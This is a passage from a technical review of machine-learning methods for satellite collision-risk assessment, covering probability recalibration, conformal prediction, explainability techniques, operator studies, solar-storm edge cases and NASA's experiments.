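A value of $b$ below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, and $a$ moves all probabilities up or down. The odds correction for a model trained on balanced classes, like that of Kalyanaraman and colleagues, is a special case in which $b$ is 1 and $a$ follows from the class shares. For the overconfident model in the table, the fit gives $b\approx0.61$ and $a\approx-2.7$. Forecasts of 90% become 20%, those of 0.1% do not change, and a forecast of 50% would become about 6%.

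Logistic scaling has only two parameters, so it can work with a few dozen high-risk events. The number of safe events hardly matters once there are thousands. Even if $b$ were known, 30 high-risk events would leave the corrected probabilities uncertain by around 20%. The method also assumes the error has this particular shape, so it can't correct a model whose predictions are too low at 1%, too high at 5% and right at 20%.

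*Isotonic regression* assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. The software sorts the held-out events by score and compares neighbouring groups. If the higher-scoring group has a lower observed frequency, the software merges the two groups and assigns their average to both. For example, if four groups of 1,000 events, in order of score, have high-risk shares of 0.5%, 3%, 2% and 8%, the middle two are out of order, so both become 2.5%.

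Isotonic regression's flexibility is dangerous when risky events are rare. If the highest-scoring held-out event ended up high-risk, the method assigns a probability of 100% to every later event that scores at least as high. It assigns exactly zero to every event that scores below the lowest-scoring risky event. It therefore suits common outcomes, or a lenient threshold that hundreds of events exceed. For a threshold of $10^{-4}$, which only 30 events in the ESA archive reached, logistic scaling is safer.

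*Variance scaling* corrects a forecast mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The analyst multiplies every $\sigma$ by the factor

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

If the errors are typically twice as large as stated, $s$ is 2. All events help estimate $s$, not just the risky ones, and 50 are enough to estimate it to within about 10% if the errors are Gaussian. With heavier tails, a few huge errors can dominate the average. Most forecasts from Guimarães and colleagues' diffusion model were close, but a few were very wrong, so scaling would make the intervals too wide for most events and still leave them too narrow for the worst ones. Variance scaling also cannot add the second peak that a forecast needs when an event's risk will either fade or jump.

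### Split conformal prediction

Recalibration makes a model more reliable if the chosen correction fits. *Conformal prediction* comes with a guarantee on coverage that holds for any model, including a bad one. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out its theory. The most practical version, *split* conformal prediction, works as follows:

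1. Train a model on one set of events.
2. Choose an error score $s(x,y)$ that is large when outcome $y$ disagrees with the model's forecast for input $x$. The simplest is $|y-\hat f(x)|$, the size of the forecast error.
3. Compute the score for each of $n$ calibration events that the model has not seen.
4. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest, $\hat q$, where $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the acceptable miss rate. The brackets mean rounding up.
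5. For a new event, return every outcome whose score is at most $\hat q$.

Suppose a model forecasts the final $\log_{10}P_c$, and an analyst has 19 calibration events and wants 90% coverage, so $k$ is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 2.4, the range extends 2.4 powers of ten on each side of every forecast. A forecast of $10^{-6}$ becomes a range from about $4\times10^{-9}$ to $2.5\times10^{-4}$.

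The guarantee is

$$\Pr\left(y_{n+1}\in C(x_{n+1})\right)\ge1-\alpha$$

where $C(x_{n+1})$ is the set returned for the new event. The proof needs one assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration events and the new event could have come in any order with equal probability. Events drawn independently from one unchanging distribution meet this condition.

The same fixed model produces the scores of all $n+1$ events, so the scores are exchangeable too. Leaving ties aside, the new score $S_{n+1}$ is equally likely to be the smallest of the $n+1$, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is no greater than the $k$-th smallest calibration score $S_{(k)}$ exactly when it is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$. Therefore

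$$\Pr\left(S_{n+1}\le S_{(k)}\right)=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge1-\alpha$$

The true outcome is in the set exactly when $S_{n+1}\le\hat q$, which proves the claim. Ties can only raise the coverage. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same inequality to set the miss rate of an alarm for aircraft tests. Without ties, coverage is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, so with many calibration events it barely exceeds the requested level. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) give both the lower and upper limits in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*.

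The model's quality affects only the size of the sets. A poor model makes large errors, which lead to a large $\hat q$ and wide intervals. The score $|y-\hat f(x)|$ gives every event an interval of the same width, while dividing it by the model's $\sigma(x)$ gives wider intervals where the model predicts larger errors. An operator who worries only about the risk being higher than forecast could use the signed error $y-\hat f(x)$ as the score, which gives only an upper limit.

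A single score can cover several quantities. Chenni and colleagues estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from images by locating 11 points on it. Following Yang and Pavone, they weight each point's error by the network's confidence and use the largest weighted error as the score. If the largest is within the limit, all 11 are, so the guarantee applies to them jointly. A model that predicts the miss vector and covariance in a later CDM could use the same kind of score, and an analyst could then search the resulting set for the lowest and highest Pc.

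A conformal set does not indicate which of its values are more likely. In the example, the range includes the usual manoeuvre threshold of $10^{-4}$, but an operator would also want to know the probability of crossing it. *Flow-Based Conformal Predictive Distributions* (2026) addresses this by combining sets at many coverage levels into a distribution. A simple approximation for a single quantity is to add each past signed error to the new forecast and count how many results exceed the threshold.

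The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn, so the coverage from any one set varies around that average. At a level of 90%, the standard deviation of that coverage is 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration events and 0.9 points with 999.

### Coverage for the events that matter

A method can meet a 99% coverage guarantee over all events and still miss every high-risk one, if fewer than 1% of events are high-risk. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which considers conformal prediction for faults in a space launcher, lists this reliance on an average as a limitation. Operators would prefer a guarantee for each conjunction, but Haußmann and colleagues note that this is generally unattainable without further assumptions. A workable compromise is to guarantee coverage within chosen groups of events.

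In *Mondrian* conformal prediction, the analyst divides the calibration events into groups and finds a separate $\hat q$ for each, so that the proof applies within every group. The groups can depend on the latest Pc, the time to TCA or the orbit, as in the calibration tests. They can also depend on the outcome, which was not possible in those tests. For each possible class, the software checks whether the new event's score is within the limit set by past events that ended in that class, and includes the class in the prediction set if it is. The set may contain "safe", "high-risk", both or neither. At least a share $1-\alpha$ of the events that end high-risk are guaranteed to have "high-risk" in their set. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a weak model would return both classes for many safe events.

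This guarantee needs enough high-risk events. The rule asks for the $k$-th smallest of $n$ scores, so $k$ can't exceed $n$:

$$(n+1)(1-\alpha)\le n\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\alpha\ge\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With $n$ calibration examples, conformal prediction has to return every possible answer to guarantee a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$, as Angelopoulos and colleagues specify. If software uses the largest calibration score instead, the guaranteed coverage is only $n/(n+1)$, whatever level the software displays.

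| High-risk calibration events | Highest coverage that can be guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 9 | 90% |
| 27 | 96.4% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 999 | 99.9% |

ESA's archive contains 30 events that reached a collision probability of $10^{-4}$. Holding back nine-tenths of them for calibration would give 27 events, enough to guarantee at most 96.4% coverage. Dividing the 27 equally among three types of orbit would lower that limit to 90% for each type. Even with all 27, a 95% guarantee would depend entirely on the largest score, which belongs to the high-risk event to which the model assigned the lowest risk.

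In ESA's competition, the ten best teams all missed the same 7% of high-risk events, which looked harmless. If that share is typical, a model can cover 95% of high-risk events only by counting some of those events as possibly high-risk, along with all the safe events that look the same. The coverage guarantee would hold, but the operator might get little help with triage.

Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for conjunctions. A change in solar activity, sensors or the mix of missions can break it, and a drop in coverage can't be detected from the sets alone.

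### A worked case from asteroid tracking

In *Comparative analysis of Neural Networks approaches for Initial Orbit Determination*, Geroni, Paoli and colleagues (2026) applied grouped conformal intervals to near-Earth asteroids. A telescope measures an asteroid's direction but not its distance, and sightings from a single night usually constrain its orbit only weakly. The researchers trained two neural networks to estimate the distance, and how fast it changes, from three sightings. One network learned from data alone, and the other's training also penalised violations of the equations of motion.

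The data came from 568,127 nights of observation, or *arcs*, of 39,031 real asteroids. All arcs of an asteroid were in the same part of the split, which left 56,773 arcs of 3,865 asteroids for testing. The researchers divided these into ten equal groups by the asteroid's apparent speed across the sky, since fast-moving objects are generally closer and easier to place. In each group, they took the 68% quantile of the absolute errors as the half-width of the interval. They report these half-widths for three broader bands, in astronomical units (AU, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun):

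| Apparent speed | Network with physics | Data-only network |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.56 AU | 0.49 AU |
| Medium | 0.33 AU | 0.26 AU |
| Fast | 0.20 AU | 0.29 AU |

A single width for all arcs would have been too narrow for slow objects and too wide for fast ones. Each group had more than 5,000 arcs, so sample size was not a problem.

The intervals are nevertheless wide, with a half-width of about 0.31 AU for a typical arc. Two-thirds of the test arcs were of objects closer than 0.484 AU, so a fixed interval from 0 to about 0.5 AU would cover roughly 68% of them with a half-width of only 0.25 AU and no observations. The comparison is slightly unfair because some of the networks' intervals include impossible negative distances, which an astronomer could cut off. It still shows why a study should report the width of a trivial interval next to its own.

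Geroni and colleagues used the whole test set for calibration and report no separate check of coverage. The arcs are also not fully exchangeable with those of a new discovery, because there are about 15 per asteroid and an object observed on many nights is counted more often than one seen only once. The researchers warn that the intervals describe the population in their data and do not measure how reliable the networks are on newly observed arcs.

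There seems to be no peer-reviewed test of conformal prediction on CDMs, so nobody knows how wide the intervals would be or how many safe events would carry a "high-risk" label. A first test could use ESA's public archive and would not require training a model. If persistence is the model, the error score is the change from the latest $\log_{10}P_c$ to the final one. Half of the 216 qualifying events that ended at or above $10^{-6}$ would be enough to calibrate that class at 99%, and the other half could be used to check whether the coverage holds.

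## Making the output explainable to an operator

A prediction set that contains both "safe" and "high-risk" shows an operator that the prediction is ambiguous, but not why. If the approaching fragment is poorly tracked, the operator can ask for more observations. If it is well tracked and close, the operator should start planning a manoeuvre. A useful explanation therefore covers which physical quantities drive the warning, what has changed since the last message, and whether the data are good enough to act on.

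Developers can make a prediction explainable to an operator by predicting physical quantities and computing the collision probability (Pc) from them, by using a model simple enough to read, or by explaining a complex model after it has produced its output.

### What analysts look at

In *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*, Ravi, Frueh and colleagues asked six analysts at five organisations, including ESA and the German Aerospace Center, to decide whether to manoeuvre in 30 conjunctions and to give their reasons. Most ranked Pc first or second in importance. They also used the miss distance, the position uncertainties and the time to TCA, and all six considered how the values had changed over successive messages.

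One analyst would have manoeuvred 17 times and another only once. Two of the analysts agreed on 37% of the events, although they would have agreed on about 51% if each had chosen the same number of manoeuvres at random. The sample exaggerates the usual level of disagreement, because Ravi and colleagues wanted borderline events and changed the hard-body radius to raise Pc.

The same evidence could also lead analysts to opposite decisions. When Pc was near the threshold and the along-track uncertainty was large, one analyst chose to manoeuvre because better tracking might raise Pc. Another took high uncertainty as a reason not to manoeuvre. An explanation that only justifies a recommendation will therefore be of little use to an analyst with a different policy, who needs to see the underlying quantities.

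Analysts also need to know whether a new message contains new information about the debris. Metz and colleagues report that only 49% of messages in ESA's archive did. The others typically updated only the satellite's orbit. A display that shows the time since the last observation of the debris would prevent an operator from mistaking several such messages for independent confirmation.

### Predicting physical quantities

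Operators first estimate where the objects will be, then calculate the risk from that estimate. Pinto and colleagues predict later CDMs instead of a risk label because a label merges these steps into a judgement that nobody can express in physical terms. They did not compute Pc from their predictions, but Metz and colleagues computed it from predicted covariances.

With this approach, an analyst can use the Pc formula to trace any change in the forecast. In the branch of the invented example where the risk faded, Pc fell by a factor of 40 between five and two days before TCA. The standard deviations shrank from 1,000 m and 100 m to 200 m and 50 m, and the estimated miss moved from 500 m and 100 m to 700 m and 50 m. Making one change at a time gives:

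| Order of changes | Pc at the start | After one change | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance, then miss | 2.7 in 10,000 | 0.30 in 10,000 | 0.07 in 10,000 |
| Miss, then covariance | 2.7 in 10,000 | 3.5 in 10,000 | 0.07 in 10,000 |

The smaller covariance accounts for most of the fall in Pc, whichever update is applied first. The new miss estimate raises Pc slightly if applied first but divides it by 4.5 if applied second, so dividing the change fairly between the two updates requires a rule.

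The formula can also explain a forecast probability. Five days before TCA, the fragment had a 21% chance of having a Pc above 1 in 10,000 three days later. With the smaller covariance, Pc exceeds that threshold only if the new estimate lies within 2.8 standard deviations of a direct hit, which the operator can check in the next message.

However, while an operator can see that Pc should fall because the covariance should shrink, they cannot see why the network predicts that the covariance will shrink. If the prediction depends on a radar observation that never takes place, the operator will not be able to tell from the calculation.

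### Rules that a person can read

A short list of rules avoids this problem because the rule that triggered the warning is the complete explanation. Ravi and colleagues wrote a set of rules for each of six analysts, based on the reasons that analyst gave. They needed only one rule for one analyst, to manoeuvre if any of the last three messages had a Pc above 1 in 1,000. Another analyst's set included a rule to manoeuvre if the debris's along-track standard deviation exceeded 10 km and Pc exceeded 6 in 100,000.

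Each set of rules reproduced all 30 of its analyst's decisions, but only because the researchers had fitted the rules to those decisions. They then tested the rule sets on 1,600 simulated encounters, half of them collisions (defined as a true miss distance below 50 m). The rule sets detected between 28% and 51% of the collisions. An LSTM trained on 6,400 similar encounters detected 93%, with about the same precision.

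This comparison doesn't show that readable models perform worse. The rules imitated human decisions on 30 altered real events, while the LSTM learned to recognise collisions in the same simulation used to test it. A fairer test would train a small decision tree on the same 6,400 encounters. If the tree performed nearly as well as the LSTM, there would be little reason to accept the less readable model.

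Developers who copy human rules must also choose whose to copy. Ravi and colleagues combined the analysts' decisions using Dempster-Shafer theory and got two decisions to manoeuvre, 26 not to, and two ties. Leaving out the most reluctant analyst raised the number of decisions to manoeuvre to six.

### NASA's fuzzy-rule experiment

Readable rules can still use an input that makes no sense. NASA's CARA programme tested *fuzzy* rules, in which a statement such as "the miss distance is small" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The system combined the rules into a score, with values near 0 meaning unsafe and near 1 safe. Its inputs were Pc, the miss distance and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

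In *Predicting Satellite Close Approaches Using Statistical Parameters*, Mashiku, Frueh and colleagues set the weights according to how well each input, on its own, separated safe from unsafe encounters. The scores were 0.9995 for Pc, 0.846 for the divergence and 0.831 for the miss distance. The divergence therefore received a high weight, but they found that it contributed nothing useful to the decision.

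The formula suggests why. In one dimension, for a satellite with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, debris with standard deviation $\sigma_s$ and an estimated separation $d$, the divergence is

$$D=\frac12\left(\ln\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_p^2}-1+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_s^2}+\frac{d^2}{\sigma_s^2}\right)$$

If the satellite's standard deviation is 10 m, the debris's is 1,000 m and both have the same estimated position, $D$ is about 4.1. $D$ is also about 4.1 when the two objects have equal standard deviations and their estimated positions are 2.9 standard deviations apart. Because the divergence depends on differences in both tracking quality and position, a high value doesn't correspond to a particular level of collision risk.

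This was also hard to predict from the weights. The five quantities that the team scored besides Pc, including the angle between the two orbits, all had weights between 0.83 and 0.89. Such a weight measures how well an input separates the cases in one dataset, not how much the input adds once Pc is known. Mashiku and colleagues concluded that the system was not explainable enough for decision-makers, even though anyone could read its rules.

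### Shapley values

When a model is too complex to read, software can assign each input a share of the output. This is called *feature attribution*. A common method uses *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages those changes over every possible order.

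Suppose a model gives these probabilities of a high-risk outcome:

| Inputs known to the model | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Miss distance only | 0.30 |
| Covariance only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.60 |

The miss distance adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.45 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.35. The covariance adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its share is 0.20. Together the two shares account for the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.60.

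For a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, let $v(S)$ be the output when the model knows only the inputs in $S$. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

The number of combinations doubles with every added input. A model with 44 inputs, like the one built by Tok and colleagues, has about 18 trillion, so software samples them or uses shortcuts that depend on the type of model.

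A trained model can't leave out an input, so the software replaces it with values from other events. The share of the prediction attributed to each input therefore depends on which events are used. Comparing a warning with the average event in an archive explains why the warning is unusual. For an operator following one conjunction, the previous message is often a better reference, because the shares then explain what has changed since that message.

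For the invented fragment, averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale removes the dependence on order. It attributes a factor of about 22 in the fall of Pc to the smaller covariance and a factor of about 1.9 to the new miss estimate, which multiply to give the total factor of 40.

### Correlated inputs

Shapley values become unstable when several inputs carry the same information. Suppose the model in the table receives the covariance as two nearly identical numbers, the latest along-track standard deviation and its average over recent messages. If the model uses only the latest value, that input has a Shapley value of 0.20 and the average has zero. If it uses only the average, the values are reversed, and if it uses both equally, each has 0.10. All three versions make nearly the same forecasts, so retraining the model can change the explanation without changing the warning.

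Replacing one correlated input at a time also creates impossible conjunctions, such as one with a short miss distance and a large separation in every direction. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's output for them is arbitrary. Software can avoid them by drawing replacements only from similar events, but it may then give a share to an input the model does not use, because that input helps predict one it does use.

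Ravi and colleagues used a simpler attribution method on their LSTM, which had the same weakness. They replaced each of ten inputs in turn with its average and measured how much the model's performance dropped. Radial separation mattered most, and Pc, which the analysts relied on, hardly mattered. The researchers consider this promising because they had defined collisions by the true miss distance.

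But the other inputs included the maximum Pc that any scaling of the covariance could produce and the scaling factor $\kappa$ that produces it. If $\kappa$ multiplies the covariance, the small-circle approximation gives

$$P_c=P_{c,\max}\,\kappa\,e^{1-\kappa}$$

Removing Pc therefore removed almost no information. The result shows that the LSTM did not need Pc as an input, but it does not show that its predictions did not depend on the collision probability.

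Metz and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied SHAP, a software library for Shapley values, to their random forest. The forest predicted the debris's final along-track standard deviation, and SHAP attributed almost all of the prediction to earlier values of the same quantity. When the researchers removed those values and retrained the forest, the most important inputs were the number of observations and a feature they call the time since the last CDM in one place and the time since the last observation in another. The retrained forest's forecasts were generally less accurate.

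The better model's explanation is essentially that the uncertainty will be large because it is large now. The weaker model's explanation is more useful to an operator because it points to missing observations, but it doesn't describe how the better model works. Showing the better model's explanation next to the tracking history would give the operator both kinds of information without confusing the two.

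Developers can reduce the instability by grouping related inputs, for example by reporting one share for all measures of separation, one for all measures of uncertainty and one for tracking history. Grouping won't help with Pc itself, which combines separation and uncertainty. Developers can also train the model several times and show the range of each share. If an input ranks first in one version of the model and sixth in the next, the ranking should not influence a decision.

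### A faithful explanation of a wrong model

An attribution can describe a model accurately even if the model is wrong about the world, but sometimes it reveals the error. For example, if a model has learned from manoeuvred events that high risks disappear on their own, its attributions may show that a high recent Pc lowered the forecast, which an analyst would find suspicious.

Other errors produce explanations that look reasonable. Two days before TCA, the fading fragment was 3.6 standard deviations from a direct hit, and an explanation could correctly attribute a model's low forecast to that distance. If the reported covariance were too small, the explanation would still be what an analyst expects, and the operator could make the wrong decision. An operator can find this error only by testing the covariances.

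Sensible attributions also don't show that a model's reported accuracy is genuine. Almutairi and Alzahrani (2025), in *Classifying Spacecraft Collision Risk*, used SHAP and four other methods to choose 25 of the 103 quantities in ESA's public archive. These included the time to TCA, the maximum Pc and the debris's along-track uncertainty, all of which an analyst would accept. But they appear to have split the data by message instead of by event, which makes their 97% accuracy unreliable.

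Attribution is often more useful to a model's developers, who have time to investigate an odd result. *Elucidating the Grey Atmosphere* (2025) applies it to a random forest that predicts upper-atmosphere density, aiming to find which inputs most influence the predictions and to fill gaps in the model using physical knowledge. Better density predictions would improve the orbit predictions behind each warning.

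### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would have to be different for the output to change. For the fading fragment, the Pc of 7 in a million would reach the manoeuvre threshold of 1 in 10,000 if the estimated miss along the long axis were 522 m instead of 700 m, or if both standard deviations were 44% larger.

The decision would change if the estimate were wrong by 178 m, which is less than its standard deviation of 200 m, or if the reported covariance were too small by 44%, which can easily happen. An operator can judge how plausible each error is, and see that the low collision probability is less reassuring than it looks. Shapley values would not show this, because they explain how the model reached its output but not how close it is to a different decision.

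These numbers come from the Pc formula, but for a learned model, software has to search for counterfactuals, which are input changes that alter the output. It usually finds many and must reject impossible ones, such as a longer miss distance with all its components unchanged. It should also leave out uninformative ones, such as a higher Pc in the latest message. A counterfactual doesn't show how likely the change is, so it should appear next to the relevant uncertainty.

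### Tests with operators

Published experiments in which conjunction analysts use a model's explanations are hard to find. Ravi and colleagues studied how analysts decide but did not show them any explanations. The word *explainable* in a paper's title usually describes the software, and showing that the explanations help anyone requires a separate test.

*Real-time triage of satellite conjunction messages* (2026) presents an explainable machine-learning framework and argues that physics-based models take too much computation for automated triage in real time. This is true of Monte Carlo simulation, but conjunction data messages often already contain a collision probability, and the standard two-dimensional integral for it is quick to compute. A triage model would be worth using only if it ranked warnings better than that probability does and its explanations helped analysts notice when the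 ranking is wrong.

The closest evidence from tests with people comes from ships. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that compare a proposed manoeuvre with an alternative. Their software plans a route by adding up separate penalties, such as those for collision risk and deviation from the planned course. It then finds the penalty that the proposed route reduces most relative to the alternative and translates it into a familiar quantity, such as the distance at closest approach.

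Four experienced marine officers each judged four simulated encounters. The explanations seemed to help them understand the system's goals, particularly in encounters with several ships, but could also increase their workload. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on demand or only in certain situations. That approach seems sensible for satellite operators too, because they dismiss most warnings quickly.

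The study had only four participants, too few to show whether explanations led to better decisions. The simulation also gave the system the other ships' exact positions, whereas uncertain positions are the main difficulty in a conjunction. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), a survey of seafarers that uses one clear and one ambiguous encounter, points out that technical success does not measure operators' comprehension, workload or trust.

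A convincing test of explanations for satellite conjunctions would give analysts simulated cases with known outcomes and forecasts, some of them wrong for reasons visible in the messages. Only half of the analysts would see explanations. If that half rejected more of the wrong forecasts than the other half did, without also rejecting more of the correct ones, the explanations would be useful. Asking analysts whether they liked the explanations would not be enough, because a clear explanation can make a wrong forecast more convincing.

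## Testing rare and unusual cases

A model is most likely to be wrong about events that its training data hardly covered, but coverage can be poor for different reasons. A fast, well-tracked crossing that ends with a Pc above 1 in 10,000 is rare, but the model can learn how covariances shrink and estimates move from thousands of similar, harmless crossings. It lacks only examples with a high final Pc. A crossing during a severe solar storm, however, may be unlike anything in the archive. Collecting more events in ordinary conditions will eventually provide enough high-Pc examples to overcome the class imbalance, but it won't prepare the model for the storm.

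### Kinds of unusual conjunction

| Kind of event | Why past events mislead | Visible in the CDM? |
|---|---|---|
| Solar storm | Drag changes after the forecast | Not before the storm |
| Unannounced manoeuvre | The satellite leaves its predicted path | Not until sensors observe it again |
| Newly tracked object | The orbit rests on few observations | Yes, from the tracking data |
| Slow encounter | The two-dimensional Pc may be wrong | Yes, from the relative speed |
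| Docked craft listed as two objects | The catalogue has two entries for one object | Yes, from a separation and speed near zero |
| Warning issued hours before TCA | The event has little or no history | Yes, from the time to TCA |

A small manoeuvre can invalidate a forecast. Changing a satellite's along-track speed by 1 cm per second moves it about 2.6 km from its predicted position within a day, and the covariance in the CDM does not account for this.

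FOD News' *Northrop Grumman Satellite Servicing Vehicle MEV-2 Passes 0.00 km From Intelsat 1002* describes a June 2026 alarm in which a monitoring service predicted that the two satellites would pass each other with no separation. They had been docked since April 2021. They keep separate catalogue numbers because MEV-2 will eventually leave to service another satellite, so any screening that compares the two catalogue entries will raise the same alarm. The standard Pc calculation fails for docked craft because they have no relative velocity and therefore no conjunction plane. A list of docked pairs solves the problem better than a learned model could, provided that somebody updates it when the craft separate. Analysts should also remove such pairs from training data, where they would appear as repeated false emergencies.

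The two-day cut-off in ESA's competition excludes late warnings, so its scores don't apply to conjunctions that first appear a few hours before closest approach.

### Three satellites and a burst of solar activity

Mashiku and colleagues follow three satellites through the same week. On day 1, Satellite A received a high-risk warning for a close approach to another object on day 5. New tracking removed the threat around day 4, and the predicted time of the approach passed. Solar activity then disturbed the orbits, and a new conjunction with the same object appeared on day 6. That risk also faded without a manoeuvre.

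Satellite B is the case from the opening section, where a warning disappeared by day 3 and came back with one day left. Satellite C made a routine manoeuvre on day 3 and had a harmless conjunction at the edge of its screening volume on day 4. After the solar activity, it had a high-risk conjunction only hours before TCA.

In all three cases, a model could have handled the early messages well and still been of little use. On day 3, a low-risk forecast for Satellite B would have agreed with the latest tracking and with most past events. For Satellite C, the messages from before its manoeuvre described a path it no longer followed. Satellite A also raises a record-keeping problem. If the software treats the day 6 conjunction as a new event, the archive records the day 5 event as a correct low-risk forecast, and the model's training data won't show that the danger returned.

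### The storm of May 2024

A much larger disturbance began on 10 May 2024. Parker and Linares (2024), in *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*, call it the largest geomagnetic storm in over 20 years. They compared official forecasts of the *ap* index, a linear-scale version of Kp, with observed values. The index reached 400. Forecasts for the start of the storm were 100 to 300 too low, even those issued the same day. Once most of the storm had passed, the same-day forecasts were far too high. Parker and Linares attribute these errors to the forecasts' reliance on persistence, the assumption that recent conditions will continue, which works reasonably well in quiet periods.

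A standard atmosphere model estimated that the density at an altitude of 400 km rose to as much as six times its value 12 hours earlier. The satellite KANOPUS-V 3 went from losing 38 m of altitude a day to losing 180 m. In an orbit with a period of about 95 minutes, an unforecast change of that size shifts a satellite about 10 km along its track after one day. The invented fragment's along-track error five days before closest approach was only about a tenth of that.

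Satellites then began to correct their altitudes. About 300 of the nearly 10,000 active satellites in low orbit had been manoeuvring before the storm. Parker and Linares estimate that nearly half of all active satellites manoeuvred in response to it, most of them Starlink satellites, which maintain their orbits automatically. Operators could not have included these manoeuvres in the paths they had submitted for screening. Parker and Linares conclude that, during the storm and for days afterwards, it was difficult or impossible for operators to identify potential conjunctions.

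During the May 2024 storm, a learned model would have received inaccurate solar forecasts, reported covariances and planned paths for other satellites all at once. Older storms are poor substitutes as training data, because the severe storm of October 2003 caused no comparable wave of manoeuvres. A more relevant test would train a model on data that include the May 2024 storm and test it on the October 2024 storm. *CosmicDancePro* (2026) gives the peak disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field as −406 nanotesla in May and −333 nanotesla in October, so the October storm was weaker but still severe.

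Testing a model on a thousand conjunctions from one geomagnetic storm would be closer to running one test case than a thousand. The storm affects every orbit at the same time, so if the model misjudges one conjunction because it underestimates drag, it will probably misjudge hundreds for the same reason.

### NASA's classifier and recurrent network

NASA's CARA programme has published the broadest set of experiments by an organisation that routinely assesses conjunctions. Its archive for 2015 to 2018 contained few high-risk events, so the researchers lowered the Pc threshold for classing an event as high-risk. They then trained a small neural network to make two yes-or-no predictions.

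In one test, Mashiku and colleagues used a network to predict whether the probability of collision (Pc) would exceed 1 in 100 million. The network was right 94.4% of the time and detected every high-risk event. But this threshold is 10,000 times lower than the usual manoeuvre threshold, so the result doesn't show that the network can recognise events that need a manoeuvre. Mashiku and colleagues call the improvement over an ordinary Pc threshold extremely marginal.

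The network also predicted whether an event's estimated miss distance would fluctuate strongly between messages. It detected 85% of the events that did and correctly ruled out 86.5% of the rest. Predictions tended to be unreliable when sensors had made few observations and when the estimated miss was short relative to its uncertainty. This is the nearest published evidence on newly tracked objects, and it suggests that a model should treat them with caution. The researchers interpret the pattern as a sign of unrealistic covariances, but large, correct covariances could also produce it. A large covariance makes the miss short relative to its uncertainty and also allows the estimate to change substantially.

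To forecast the miss distance at TCA, the team trained an LSTM on events with miss distances below 5 km, using up to 18 quantities per message, including drag and space weather data. With the best inputs, forecasts made an average of 1.8 days before TCA had an average error of 211 m and a maximum error of 2,480 m. Errors were larger for events whose predicted miss distances fluctuated more. Mashiku and colleagues call this relationship linear but also write that the error roughly doubled with each extra metre of fluctuation, which would be exponential growth. They probably mean that the error rose by about two metres for each extra metre.

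The average error is a poor guide to the error on dangerous cases, because only 27 of the 782 events were high-risk. If the test had the same mix, an average error of 1,000 m on the high-risk events and 183 m on the others would still give 211 m overall. The LSTM also predicted a single distance without a range, and the researchers report no persistence baseline for it. An error of 211 m is unimportant if the predicted distance is 4 km, but if it is 200 m, the objects could either narrowly miss or collide.

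Deeper networks trained on 1,000 simulated samples appeared to perform better. The best one used Pc, the miss distance in standard deviations and the angle between the orbits, and its outputs correlated at about 0.96 with the correct answers. But the team's other simulated cases were random variations of eight encounters. If these 1,000 samples were made the same way, the random split put variations of each encounter in both the training and the test data. Holding out every variation of one encounter would have tested the network on an encounter it hadn't seen in training.

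### NASA's verdict

In the 2025 summary of their work, Mashiku and colleagues conclude that the methods tried so far "have not shown promise for applicability in risk assessment". They are slightly milder in the full paper, where they consider automated decision systems not currently viable but leave open the possibility that hybrids of physics and machine learning could be useful, for instance to select the events that deserve an analyst's attention.

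There is no archive of real collisions to learn from, and many of the closest approaches on record ended with a manoeuvre. Each high-risk event has few messages. Every new model needed a more restricted dataset than the one before, so the most sophisticated models had the fewest examples. Better record-keeping could ease some of these problems over time.

Their other reasons would still apply even with more data. A CDM doesn't show when sensors will next observe the debris or what they will find, and simulated events that started from the same encounter often developed in completely different ways. Unrealistic covariances undermine any method that relies on them. The researchers also found that the networks gave operators too little insight into the physical reasons for a prediction. They had the same problem in the fuzzy-rule experiment, even though the rules were readable.

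The conclusion is convincing for the models that NASA tested, but the data come from years when solar activity was declining, before companies launched the large constellations. The LSTM had two layers and did not estimate its own uncertainty, and NASA did not test ensembles, Transformers or conformal prediction. A newer design could do better, but tests so far have been too small to show it. For example, the hybrid network of Tok and colleagues missed 3 of 16 risky events, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 46% for its true miss rate.

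### How little a small test proves

Even a perfect test result leaves considerable doubt. If a model misses a share $m$ of high-risk events, the probability that it misses none of $n$ independent ones is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-m)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

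| High-risk events tested without a miss | Miss rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

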